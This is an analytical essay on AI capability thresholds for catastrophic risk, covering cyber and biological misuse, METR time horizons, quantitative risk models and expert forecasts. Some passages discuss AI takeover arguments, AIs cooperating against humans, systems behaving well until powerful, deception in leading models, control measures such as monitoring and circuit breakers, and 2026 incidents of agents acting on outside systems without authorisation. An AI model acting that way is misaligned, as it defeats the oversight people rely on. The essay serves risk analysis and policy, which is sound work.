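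The arithmetic is right, but it depends on every attempt being independent and having the same chance of success. Copies of the same program would mostly fail for the same reasons, and if the method exceeds their abilities, the chance is zero however often they try. The first requirement is also very demanding, because a system that could design a way to kill everyone would need knowledge that probably no human has. The post therefore doesn't really show that ordinary expertise plus agency is enough to cause extinction.

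### Cyber security

In cyber security, a model can apply its knowledge entirely in software. It can write code to exploit a flaw in a program, run the code, see what went wrong and try again within seconds. Unlike biological work, this requires no manual skill or supply of living cells. A model that can give a correct answer therefore mostly needs agency to carry out a successful attack.

OpenAI's Critical level for cyber security requires agency. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cyber security only seven months earlier.

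Astra lacked knowledge as well as a laboratory when it fell short of Critical in biology, so its result doesn't show that physical means make the difference. OpenAI's four biology tests required only predictions, which the model could make without a laboratory. The two shortcomings may be connected, because a model can practise on software as often as its developer likes and get immediate feedback, while data from biological experiments are slow and expensive to collect. If so, a lack of physical means limits what a model can learn as well as what it can do.

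Kapoor and Narayanan compare biology and cybersecurity in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They accept the execution argument for biology and add that governments can intervene at each of the physical steps. Cyber attacks offer fewer chances to intervene, but automated tools that are freely available and have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years have helped defenders a lot, because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan still think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

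Even a very successful cyber attack would probably leave most people alive, and engineers can usually restore the affected systems. Cyber ability seems to matter more to existential risk as a way to get things such as money, servers and control of machines.

### How long models can work alone

The best-known measure of agency is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the figure rises from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023) to about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). For Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it was about 12 hours. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have recently estimated that the time horizon doubles roughly every four months.

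METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could only say that its time horizon was at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above that unreliable because its current task set has too few long tasks. That month it also corrected a modelling error, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

A horizon of 16 hours is two working days, but the projects Karnofsky describes would take months or years. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take seven more doublings. If the recent rate continues, that would take a little over two years, which is soon enough to matter for policy.

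The figure does not show how long a model can safely work alone, because it describes tasks that a model fails half the time. If a plan had ten stages, each with a 50% chance of success and no second attempts, it would work about once in a thousand tries. A model that can check its work and start again will do much better, but checking and restarting are easier in software than in a laboratory. Most of METR's tasks are also software tasks with a clear goal and a score, and nobody is trying to stop the model. Models still need help with real work. Help Net Security, a news site, reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

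However, an agent doesn't need a long horizon to cause trouble. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses several incidents in 2026 in which agents at OpenAI and Anthropic acted on outside computer systems without authorisation.

### A person can supply the agency

One reader of *Minimum Viable Exterminator* objected that its requirements were too strong, because an AI system doesn't have to be an agent, act in the world or accept extermination as a goal if a human can use it to form a plan that leads to extinction. Another suggested that a model might design viruses while a sect did the laboratory work. Nuclear weapons have no agency either, and they are dangerous because people with plans control them.

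This objection seems correct, though limited. If a person can supply the goal, the persistence and the judgement, then a threshold based only on what a model does by itself would be triggered too late. Evaluators should also test what the model can do when a capable person directs it.

But relying on a person for agency also limits the risk. The earlier arguments suggest that few people want to kill everyone. Those who do must sleep, recruit helpers and avoid arrest, and each can direct only so many projects at once. An autonomous system would relax most of these limits. This would happen gradually, with attackers having to do less planning and recruit fewer accomplices as models need less direction, until perhaps they only have to want the outcome.

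The objection also doesn't show that graduate-level knowledge is a sufficient threshold, because a human who supplies the agency still faces the execution barrier. Reaching existential scale is harder still, since an attack by a few people usually ends when they are caught. The clearest exception is a person or government that used AI to take permanent control of the world. That would be an existential catastrophe by most definitions, even if the AI had no goals of its own.

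### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that capability is not the same as power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In their account of the usual worry, growing capability gives AI systems increasing power, which leads to loss of control. They say that people who fear superintelligence have mostly given up on keeping more capable systems from gaining power, and instead try to make powerful systems harmless by giving them the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but they want people to limit how much power AI systems get.

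They expect that having a human approve every decision would turn into rubber-stamping, but they list many other methods. Companies can give each system access only to what its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. They also think companies will have commercial reasons to extend trust slowly. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" ignores traffic laws or tries to steal. Its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions.

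This is a serious reply to Karnofsky, who assumes that companies will integrate AI throughout the economy and give it control of machines. Knowing biology doesn't give a model a bank account or a laboratory, and people can decide whether it gets them. On this view, regulators should pay more attention to permissions than to exam scores.

The weakest part of the reply is the assumption that a system's behaviour in minor jobs is a good guide to its behaviour in important ones. A system with strategic awareness might behave well until it had enough power to stop doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem and also expect AI to help detect it. Sotala's unfailing adviser is another difficulty, since it gains influence by passing every test its owners set. Narayanan and Kapoor also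 exclude military AI from their analysis, although armies have some of the strongest reasons to connect AI systems to dangerous machines.

They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question. This uncertainty is a reason to do the research, but it isn't evidence that the risk is zero.

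Their argument about slow adoption only partly applies to misuse because, as they point out, an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. In their later essay on the 2026 incidents, they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with more capable agents, but only if companies and governments invest enough in it.

### Rivals and warning signs

One objection is that states, companies and armies would resist an attempted AI takeover and would have AI systems of their own. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about new technology, but he replies that a balance of power between human groups would not help if the AIs on every side cooperated against humans. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

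That reply depends on his initial assumption that AIs from different developers would share a goal or at least be willing to cooperate. If they had different goals, some might side with humans or expose the others. Sotala's rival systems, each afraid that another will act first, don't cooperate, and people eventually contain them after catastrophic losses. Without wide coordination among the AIs, the argument from numbers supports a catastrophic risk better than an existential one.

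There would probably also be warning signs. *Minimum Viable Exterminator* predicts that several failed attempts would precede a successful one, and that those people discovered could lead to regulation of autonomous systems. Karnofsky agrees that some warnings are likely but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can quickly go from apparent calm to open fighting once they see a chance of winning. A strategic system would also have reason to avoid attempts likely to fail, so warnings are more likely to come from systems that plan badly, and the forum post predicts that some of their failures would go unnoticed.

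## The view that only scarce expertise should count

On the narrowest of the four views, a threshold for the worst harms should depend on expertise that only a few specialists have, not on what a determined person could learn from a university library. Anthropic's CB-2 and one part of OpenAI's Critical level come close to this view.

On this view, standard knowledge lets an attacker build known weapons at most. The harm from these weapons is limited because people have experience with them and have vaccines, treatments and emergency plans for some. To do more damage than past pandemics, an attacker would need something new to the defenders. Only a few specialists could develop it, so a model makes such a catastrophe more likely only if it can replace them.

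### Why novelty matters

Montague (2023) argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that a biological agent could cause a global catastrophe only if it spread widely by itself and was new to the people defending against it. He uses smallpox to show why novelty matters. If smallpox returned, he thinks it could probably be contained, because doctors would already have vaccines, treatments and ways to diagnose it, and officials would know from the first confirmed patients that they faced a global emergency. When COVID-19 appeared, by contrast, scientists needed many months to establish whether masks helped and how often people without symptoms spread the virus.

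Familiarity doesn't guarantee a good response, though. By the end of 2020 scientists understood the new coronavirus fairly well and had effective vaccines, but about five million of the seven million confirmed deaths came later. New variants caused many of those deaths, which fits Montague's view that novelty is a matter of degree. The variants also make the boundary between known and novel weapons harder to draw than the argument's proponents assume.

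Novelty also hinders the attacker. Montague argues that nobody can calculate from a new agent's design how it will spread, because that depends mostly on the hosts and their behaviour. The COVID-19 virus has 25 genes and humans have about 27,000, so studying the virus alone would not have revealed that people without symptoms would pass it on. A developer would have to test each version under realistic conditions, which is slow and expensive. Montague thinks this testing is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, though he doesn't derive those figures. He concludes that lone attackers and very small groups could not do it. States could, but they mostly have easier ways to fight wars, so he worries most about organisations like Aum Shinrikyo.

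If Montague is right, scarce expertise may be the wrong thing to measure. He writes that the obstacle is a lack of data about the real world, which even a superintelligent AI could not overcome by reasoning. A model that replaced a leading specialist would then leave the hardest part of the project undone. His argument supports the claim that few actors could cause the worst harm, but the barrier in his argument is money and facilities, much as in the execution view, whereas CB-2 assumes that the main barrier is expertise.

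### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model to find out which kind of actor carries more of the risk. They treat an attack as a chain of independent steps that must all succeed. An actor's chance of completing a step follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for weak actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off for strong ones. Actors' power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

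An actor with a chance *p* of completing each step completes a chain of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. Suppose that 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance at every step and 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance. With these invented figures, the expected number of successful attacks depends heavily on the length of the chain:

| Steps in the chain | Successes by weak actors | Successes by strong actors |
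|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |

The full model in *Who Should We Fear More* behaves the same way. If an attack happens, a strong actor is more likely to be responsible, but weak actors can quickly become the more likely attackers as the number of steps falls. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest step is the main limit on who succeeds.

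This last result supports the scarce-expertise view if developing something novel is the hardest step, because weak actors would still be stuck there even if a model made every other step easy. But an attack with a known agent doesn't include that step, and a model that removed one or two of the remaining steps could shift the risk towards the many weak actors.

Montague says Sandberg and Nelson showed that weak actors make up most of the danger, but in their model this is true only when the chain of steps is short. The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* does hold that weak actors are most of the danger. It attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and claims that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI will remove whole steps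 for such people or only make the steps a little easier.

### Moulange's argument about middling skill

Richard Moulange, who worked on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thinks companies have focused on the wrong people. In a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had "always been a bit unsatisfied" with thresholds based on whether AI helps novices make known weapons. He suspects companies chose novices partly because undergraduates are cheap and easy to recruit for experiments.

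In 2024 Moulange and his colleagues compared five types of actor, from novices and highly capable individuals to groups of increasing ability. They expected AI to help those in the middle of this range most. They expected novices to mostly fail even with help, and the most capable groups to gain little unless they wanted something much worse than any known virus, because the Soviet programme could already produce pandemic viruses in the 1980s.

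The companies' stated reason for starting with novices was that they have the most to gain and so would benefit first. Moulange replies that AI coding tools help software engineers far more than people who have never programmed. He also points to tests in which people with PhD-level training did better with newer models, while most published tests on novices had found little benefit. (A later section covers these experiments.)

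His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested thinking of this as an S-curve of success against expertise, similar to the one in Sandberg and Nelson's model. Advice helps most where the curve is steep, and the steep part moves with the difficulty of the task. For a simple chemical attack, novices might gain the most. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, so perhaps only a state programme or, as Moulange added, a top academic laboratory would be close enough to success for AI to matter.

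Moulange's argument supports only part of the narrow view. His example of a highly capable individual is Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters case. A specialist like Ivins may need ordinary graduate-level knowledge from another field, and a model could help him a great deal by supplying it, without providing any scarce expertise. Such a specialist is too skilled to be the user in CB-1 and lacks the well-funded team described in CB-2.

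### Righetti's three thresholds

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report published by GovAI, tries to convert the results of capability tests into expected deaths. He considers only attacks by one to five people who use a virus to start an epidemic, and he proposes three thresholds:

- *Virus Discovery*: a model helps to identify a virus that could cause an epidemic, either through new science or by bringing together sensitive findings that are already public.
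- *AI Lab Coach*: a model teaches laboratory skills well enough that, in a randomised trial, an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) could make a virus as complex as influenza.
- *AI Ops Coach*: a model helps to plan an attack, and an expert panel judges the plans satisfactory.

Only the Virus Discovery threshold concerns scarce expertise, and even it partly covers published information. Righetti multiplies estimates of how many people have the ability, how many would try, how many would get past the authorities, how often an epidemic would follow, and how many people it would kill.

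| Scenario, without new safeguards | Expected deaths a year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold crossed | 2,000 | 146 to 35,000 |
| Lab Coach and Ops Coach | 14,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |
| All three | 50,000 | 3,000 to 984,000 |

In the middle scenario, the chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) reviewed the work, and their median estimate for that scenario was 8,000 deaths a year. The ranges are wide because several inputs are little better than informed guesses.

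These estimates are evidence against a threshold that ignores widely taught skills. In them, crossing the two coaching thresholds multiplies expected deaths by seven without any new discovery, and adding Virus Discovery multiplies deaths by about another 3.5. Righetti estimates that crossing the coaching thresholds would cause around $100 billion in damage a year and concludes that it would probably require targeted safeguards.

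Righetti's rounded inputs also show the shift from strong to weak actors that Sandberg and Nelson's model predicts. At present, PhDs in laboratory biology account for about half of the expected attempts by people able to make a virus, ignoring the chance that the authorities stop them. Once a model crosses both coaching thresholds, the PhDs' share falls to about a tenth. Their ability doubles, but the share of the roughly 20 million STEM graduates who could do the work rises from 1% to 11%.

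The death tolls Righetti considers fall far short of extinction. He assumes that an epidemic of this kind would kill about 2.5 million people, and the upper end of his range is 10 million, or roughly one person in 800. He suggests treating his figures as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI, because he studies how known skills might spread, not how much worse the most skilled actors could make an attack.

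### From a pandemic to extinction

The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk from engineered pandemics is at the high end of those published. In *The Precipice* (2020), he puts the risk by 2100 at 1 in 30, compared with 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. This large difference fits the claim that the worst harm requires something new.

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, argues in *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* that Ord doesn't give enough support for either number. The biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie are at the low end, with many estimates orders of magnitude below those of people like Ord. An estimate two orders of magnitude below Ord's would be 1 in 3,000. Thorstad thinks even Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer little credible support for their figures.

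A pandemic is much more likely than extinction. Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1 to 2%, and said a panel convened by the Forecasting Research Institute had reached a similar figure. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, spread evenly over 80 years, is about 0.04% a year. If AI-enabled pandemics happened at a rate of 1% a year and were the only source of Ord's risk, about one in 24 of them would have to destroy humanity or its future. No recorded pandemic has come close to doing that, so the case for a high estimate depends on pathogens unlike any so far.

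Moulange believes such pathogens are possible. He rejects the saying that nature is the world's worst bioterrorist, noting that engineers already make materials much stronger than natural ones. But engineers can test a new material whenever they like, and Montague argues that nobody can easily do this with a spreading disease. Montague also thinks a deadlier COVID-19 would probably have spread less, because its victims would have stayed at home. Moulange accepts some trade-off between deadliness and spread, but points out that some rabbit viruses kill more than 90% of the animals they infect. Rabbits have survived as a species, however, and a disease that killed 90% of all humans would leave about 800 million survivors.

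He is sceptical that a superintelligent AI would release a pathogen that spreads unnoticed and then kills everyone at once, though he doesn't rule it out. He is more worried about mirror bacteria, which he calls an "extinction-level concern" because the immune systems of humans and many other species might not recognise them. Like Amodei, the geneticist George Church fears that AI could speed up the creation of mirror bacteria.

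Mirror bacteria fit the scarce-expertise view better than any other example, since very few laboratories could attempt to make them. But expertise alone would not be enough to make them. Moulange told Wiblin that a superintelligence would still need a laboratory, sophisticated equipment and people able to use it.

### Known pathogens, hard tests and late warnings

One objection to this view is that a known pathogen could still kill millions. War on the Rocks (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief scientist on the 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4. He said that someone could try to make something like COVID-19 or a more dangerous flu, and that the company's modelling suggested this "might be possible". Such an attack would not be existential, as supporters of the narrow view can reply, but a developer that used only their threshold would have no reason to put safeguards on a model that made the attack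 easier.

Scarce expertise is also hard to test for. CB-2 refers to specialists who number only in the hundreds, so a trial with 50 of them would need a large share of all those in the world. Moulange notes that even trials with PhDs have been too small to give precise results. Written tests have no answer key for something that no one has made, and making it to check the answer would be indefensible. OpenAI's prediction tasks partly avoid this problem by using unpublished results from real experiments, but predicting a measurement is only a small part of what a leading specialist does.

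A threshold at this level may also come too late. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an essay in TIME, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who co-authored the risk-chain model, warn that safety systems designed to "only flash red for the apocalypse" will miss earlier signals. They suggest that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. Defences also take years to develop. Vaccines against whole families of viruses are still in clinical trials, and a government that waited until a model could replace a leading virologist might have only months to finish them.

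Anthropic's and OpenAI's two-level systems deal with much of this, because the lower level brings in safeguards early and the upper level is kept for novel threats. The view that only scarce expertise should count then applies just to the upper level, and the lower level covers the deaths from known skills that Righetti describes. The lower level can also serve as a warning that the upper one is near, although OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cyber security in seven months.

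The warning works only if models cross the two levels in order. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* distinguishes language models, which could soon give novices step-by-step guidance, from biological design tools, which might in the future help people develop more harmful or novel pathogens. A design tool could be useless to a novice but still help a skilled team with the part of the work the team couldn't do, so it might reach the upper level without ever reaching the lower one.

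## How risk models weigh knowledge against execution

The four views disagree about what stops most attacks, and a risk model turns that disagreement into numbers that people can argue about one at a time. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a formula that is common in other dangerous industries:

*risk = attempts per year × probability of success × harm from each success*

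The result is the expected harm per year. If two groups a year each attempted something with a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, the expected harm would be 20 deaths a year.

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, object that developers set thresholds by what a model can do, which is only a source of risk. A capability matters only if it changes one of the three numbers in the formula, and a GPQA score doesn't show which number changes or by how much. Aviation regulators instead limit the risk itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures serious enough to prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

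In risk models, knowledge and execution both affect the estimated probability that an attack succeeds. Analysts divide the attack into stages and estimate the probability of success at each one separately. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this technique to a 1975 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of nuclear reactors. Meltdowns were too rare to estimate their probability by counting them, so the study divided a meltdown into smaller failures, assigned each a probability and combined the probabilities.

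If every stage must succeed, the chance of overall success is the product of the stages' probabilities, as in Sandberg and Nelson's model. Their model treats the stages as independent, but here each probability is the chance of completing a stage after completing the earlier ones.

### A worked example

Suppose an attack has four stages. A would-be attacker has a 0.2 chance of getting the planning right and a 0.1 chance of succeeding at each of acquisition, production and delivery. These numbers are invented.

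| | Planning | Each of the other three | Chance of success | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| Much better planning | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0009 | 4.5 |
| Other stages double | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0016 | 8 |
| Both changes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0072 | 36 |

An AI model that only taught people the science would mostly improve the planning. Planning already has a 0.2 chance of success, so perfecting it would raise an attacker's overall chance at most fivefold, to one in a thousand. The three practical stages have much more room for improvement, since the chance of success at each could rise tenfold.

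The limit of five depends on the starting value, though. For a person who would get the plan right only once in a hundred attempts, perfect advice would multiply the chance of success by 100, but only to one in a thousand. Both figures are accurate, so the same case can be used to argue that knowledge is dangerous or that execution is the barrier.

The number of attempts can matter more than either change. With ten attempts a year, the starting point implies one success every 500 years. Much better planning shortens that to about 110 years, and doubling the success rates of the other stages as well shortens it to 14. With no improvement at any stage, a hundredfold increase in attempts, to 1,000 a year, would lead to one success every five years.

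Attempts may not rise as fast as the number of capable people, however. In Righetti's scenario with AI coaching for both laboratory work and attack planning, the number of people able to make a virus rises about tenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, partly because he expects the newcomers to be less likely to try. He puts the annual rate of attempts at about 0.3 per million for PhDs in laboratory biology and 0.06 per million for science graduates with AI help, the opposite of what Amodei's argument about loners would suggest.

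Righetti estimates that graduates would make attempts half as often without AI help. He doubled the rate for those with AI help because more people might try if they knew that a model would greatly improve their chances. A higher probability of success can thus raise the number of attempts, an effect that analysts will miss if they estimate the two separately.

### When the stages aren't separate

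The simple product assumes one route through each stage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers may have several routes through acquisition and delivery, and need only one to work at each stage. If a stage has three independent routes, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. Having three such routes at both acquisition and delivery raises the chance of success in the worked example from 0.0002 to about 0.0015, even if nobody's skill improves.

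This probably overestimates the attacker's chances, since they may not have the time or money to try every route and may fail at all of them for the same reason. But it shows how knowledge can affect a practical stage. A model that described a second route would raise the attacker's chance of getting through that stage, even if it supplied no materials or skill.

Skill also carries over from one stage to the next. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled and has a 0.55 chance of completing each of three practical stages, while the other nine have a 0.05 chance. The average at each stage is still 0.1, and multiplying the three averages gives 0.001. But the share of attackers who would complete all three stages is about 0.017, nearly 17 times as many, and almost all of them are skilled. Only a tenth of attackers complete the first stage, but about a third of those complete the second, and about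 half of the remainder complete the third, because the group that passes each stage is more skilled than the group that entered it.

If a model then improved everyone's planning equally, nearly all of the added risk would come from the skilled tenth. An average over all users would hide this, so Anterola and colleagues want separate estimates for each type of attacker. Chan and colleagues also recommend modelling each type separately, and add that insiders are a special case because they can bypass checks that would stop an outsider.

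A Bayesian network is a more elaborate model that records which stages depend on which others. Jackson and colleagues note that simpler models often leave out these dependencies. But a Bayesian network requires many more estimates, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones.

Advice that helps with execution would raise the estimated risk most. In the worked example, doubling the chance of success at each of the three practical stages raises the overall chance more than improving planning from 0.2 to 0.9, because modest gains at several stages multiply. A tutor who helps a beginner notice mistakes could therefore add more risk than one who gives a perfect lecture, even if the beginner remains clumsy.

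Anterola and colleagues think AI may already be weakening the practical barriers. They cite systems that automate experimental design and others that use smart glasses to guide laboratory workers. None of this work demonstrates a complete weapon. They call the protection that hard practical stages provide "a monitored, time-limited assumption".

### Each view as a claim about one number

The argument that widely taught expertise is enough is mainly about the number of attempts, so how widely a developer releases a model matters as much as what the model knows. Anterola and colleagues include a multiplier for breadth of access, which is 1 for public access through a company's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for weights that anyone can download. A threshold based on an exam score doesn't account for these differences.

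The execution view is that the practical stages are unlikely to succeed and that advice barely changes their chances. An experiment in which beginners did much better laboratory work with a model's help would be strong evidence against this view.

The agency view is harder to assign to one number. Karnofsky's argument about millions of copies concerns the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues similarly argue that once AI systems can carry out cyber attacks by themselves, the number of attacks may depend on what AI can do rather than on how many people want to attack. Carlsmith's argument is more about harm, since a system that resists correction could make a disaster permanent when people would otherwise recover from it. Such a system might also find its own way to its goal, in which case a list of stages written for human attackers would be the wrong risk model.

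The view that only scarce expertise should count is a claim about harm, and in Righetti's estimates harm can increase much more than attempts do. When he adds AI help with discovering a virus, the number of capable people stays at 981,000 and the annual chance of an epidemic rises only from about 1% to 1.3%. Expected deaths rise mostly because he assumes that an average epidemic of this kind would kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

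The average death toll depends heavily on very rare events. Righetti compared several estimates of how deadly epidemics are, and most implied an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The subject experts he surveyed thought human-caused epidemics on that scale were far less likely than the historical record of natural ones implies. He suggests this may be because such a virus is much harder to design.

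### A common minimum threshold

Anterola and colleagues try to use the formula to set a threshold that all developers could share. Each company could adopt a stricter one but not a looser one, and all would measure it the same way. They worry that when thresholds are too different to compare, a company can choose a weak one while claiming that its commitments are much like its rivals', and the rivals then feel pressure to choose weak ones too.

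In biology, the wording is a smaller problem than expected for the field as a whole. CB-1, High and Google DeepMind's single level all describe help for people with limited expertise or resources, but it is difficult to decide what to measure.

One risk model divides a biological attack into six stages, and information is the main barrier only in the first. AI developers' tests mostly cover that stage and parts of a later one. The field has no agreed way to test AI models on the stages with the worst potential consequences.

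Anterola and colleagues therefore call expert-level performance on written tests of laboratory skill "a precondition here, not a trigger". A model would have to reach that level before stronger evidence became relevant. Leading models already score far above virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a threshold at expert level would have the same problem as one based on GPQA.

The proposed trigger would depend on the practical stages. Experts would estimate, as a range, how much an AI model improves each stage. A computer would then draw a value from each range and multiply the values together, repeating this thousands of times to produce a range for the overall improvement. A model would cross the threshold if the improvement at the 90th percentile exceeded a figure fixed in advance, such as a doubling, and came mainly from the practical stages. Taken literally, this rule is cautious,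 because a one-in-ten chance of a doubling would be enough.

The restriction to practical stages needs a better justification than the paper gives. Anterola and colleagues write that gains at the informational stages would leave the chance of success unchanged, but their formula implies otherwise. In the worked example, better planning alone multiplied the chance of success by 4.5, well over a doubling. The restriction makes sense if attackers could already plan well without AI, since a model would then add little. It also makes sense if regulators care about the final probability and not the multiple, but then the threshold shouldn't be a multiple.

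Nobody can apply the rule yet, because the estimates for the practical stages don't exist. Anterola and colleagues find that biology has no test that covers the whole chain, is validated by the wider research community, and still leaves leading models room to improve. Cyber security comes much closer, with a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. In the results they collect, no model finished it before April 2026, when GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. The nearest equivalent in biology is a set of trials that Anthropic runs with experts, which outsiders can't repeat.

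Analysts can also compare cyber estimates with breach reports and records of known software flaws, but they can't check biological estimates this way because there have been effectively no sophisticated modern attacks. Nobody has observed the whole chain succeed, and any death toll is hypothetical. The biological estimates for each stage are therefore organised expert opinion, which more careful surveys can improve but can't test against real attacks.

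Murray and colleagues note that the absence of attacks puts an upper limit on the risk, but the limit is loose. If the true risk were 0.15% a year, Righetti's estimate for the present, the chance of 50 years without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would be about 93%. If it were 1% a year, his estimate with AI coaching, the chance would still be about 60%. Fifty years without such an epidemic would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure, even though the difference might decide whether expensive safeguards are worthwhile.

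The proposed minimum concerns mass casualties, so it would also miss smaller attacks. SB 53 covers much smaller incidents too, which is why Anterola and colleagues present the minimum as a supplement to the law. Legislators who want a standard method have few examples to follow. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term, and Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report that the field has no consensus on what it means.

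### Forecasts that depend on what AI can do

Another approach is to ask people to estimate the overall risk without dividing it into stages. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported how 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then re-estimated it under 13 assumptions about what AI could do, and under further assumptions about safeguards.

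| Assumption | Experts' median for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The experts' risk estimate was five times higher given a result on a written test, which seems to support a threshold based on knowledge. But their estimate was slightly higher for the test result than for the assumption that half of all non-experts could actually make the virus. Being able to make the virus is much closer to an attack, so it ought to raise the risk more, unless the test result made the experts think of other abilities as well.

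Most participants expected AI to match the best team only after 2030, so they may have imagined the AI they expected to exist by then, with many other abilities that weren't part of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025. It is unclear whether a forecast of 1.5% applies to a model that reached this level years early and lacked those other abilities.

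A later survey gives some reason to doubt that passing the test by itself raised the risk fivefold. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had passed the test. Their median estimate for a similar outcome in 2028 was again 0.3%, when a fivefold increase should have produced a higher figure. The comparison is imperfect because the participants and the exact question differed, and developers had introduced stronger safeguards by then.

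The later survey mainly tested how well people could predict the results of a laboratory trial with novices, which the next section covers. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI models as well, but the trial found no significant benefit from the models. Forecasters had therefore overestimated how much models would help with lab work, even though they had underestimated how soon models would succeed on a written test. We would expect this pattern if the execution view is right that test scores reveal little about practical help.

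Virologists made the least accurate predictions, with a median of 40% for the AI group, and superforecasters made the most accurate, with a median of 16%. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences noisy. Still, the virologists' inaccuracy is worrying for risk models that rely on specialists to estimate each stage, because the trial measured one of the few stages where anyone can check the estimates.

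After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate the risk if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold difference in success rate only slightly more than doubled the estimated risk.

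Under the formula, a fivefold gain in novices' chance of success would multiply the risk by five if all of the risk came from novices and nothing else changed. The risk would rise to 0.7% if about a third of the original risk came from novices and the rest came from sources that their skill doesn't affect, such as trained attackers and laboratory accidents. (The survey counted accidental outbreaks as human-caused.) The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their answers are consistent with novices accounting for a minority of the risk.

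In the 2025 study, the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% when the experts assumed safeguards also fits a chain of stages, where a new obstacle at one stage can offset help at another. In the worked example, screening that cut the chance of acquisition from 0.1 to 0.02 would more than cancel the gain from much better planning. The experts' scenario was demanding, however, because it required models to be proprietary and protected against jailbreaks, and the major economies to mandate screening of customers and orders.

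A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. In the later survey's first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. Their answers moved closer together after they saw the trial result and one another's forecasts, which could mean they learned something or copied each other.

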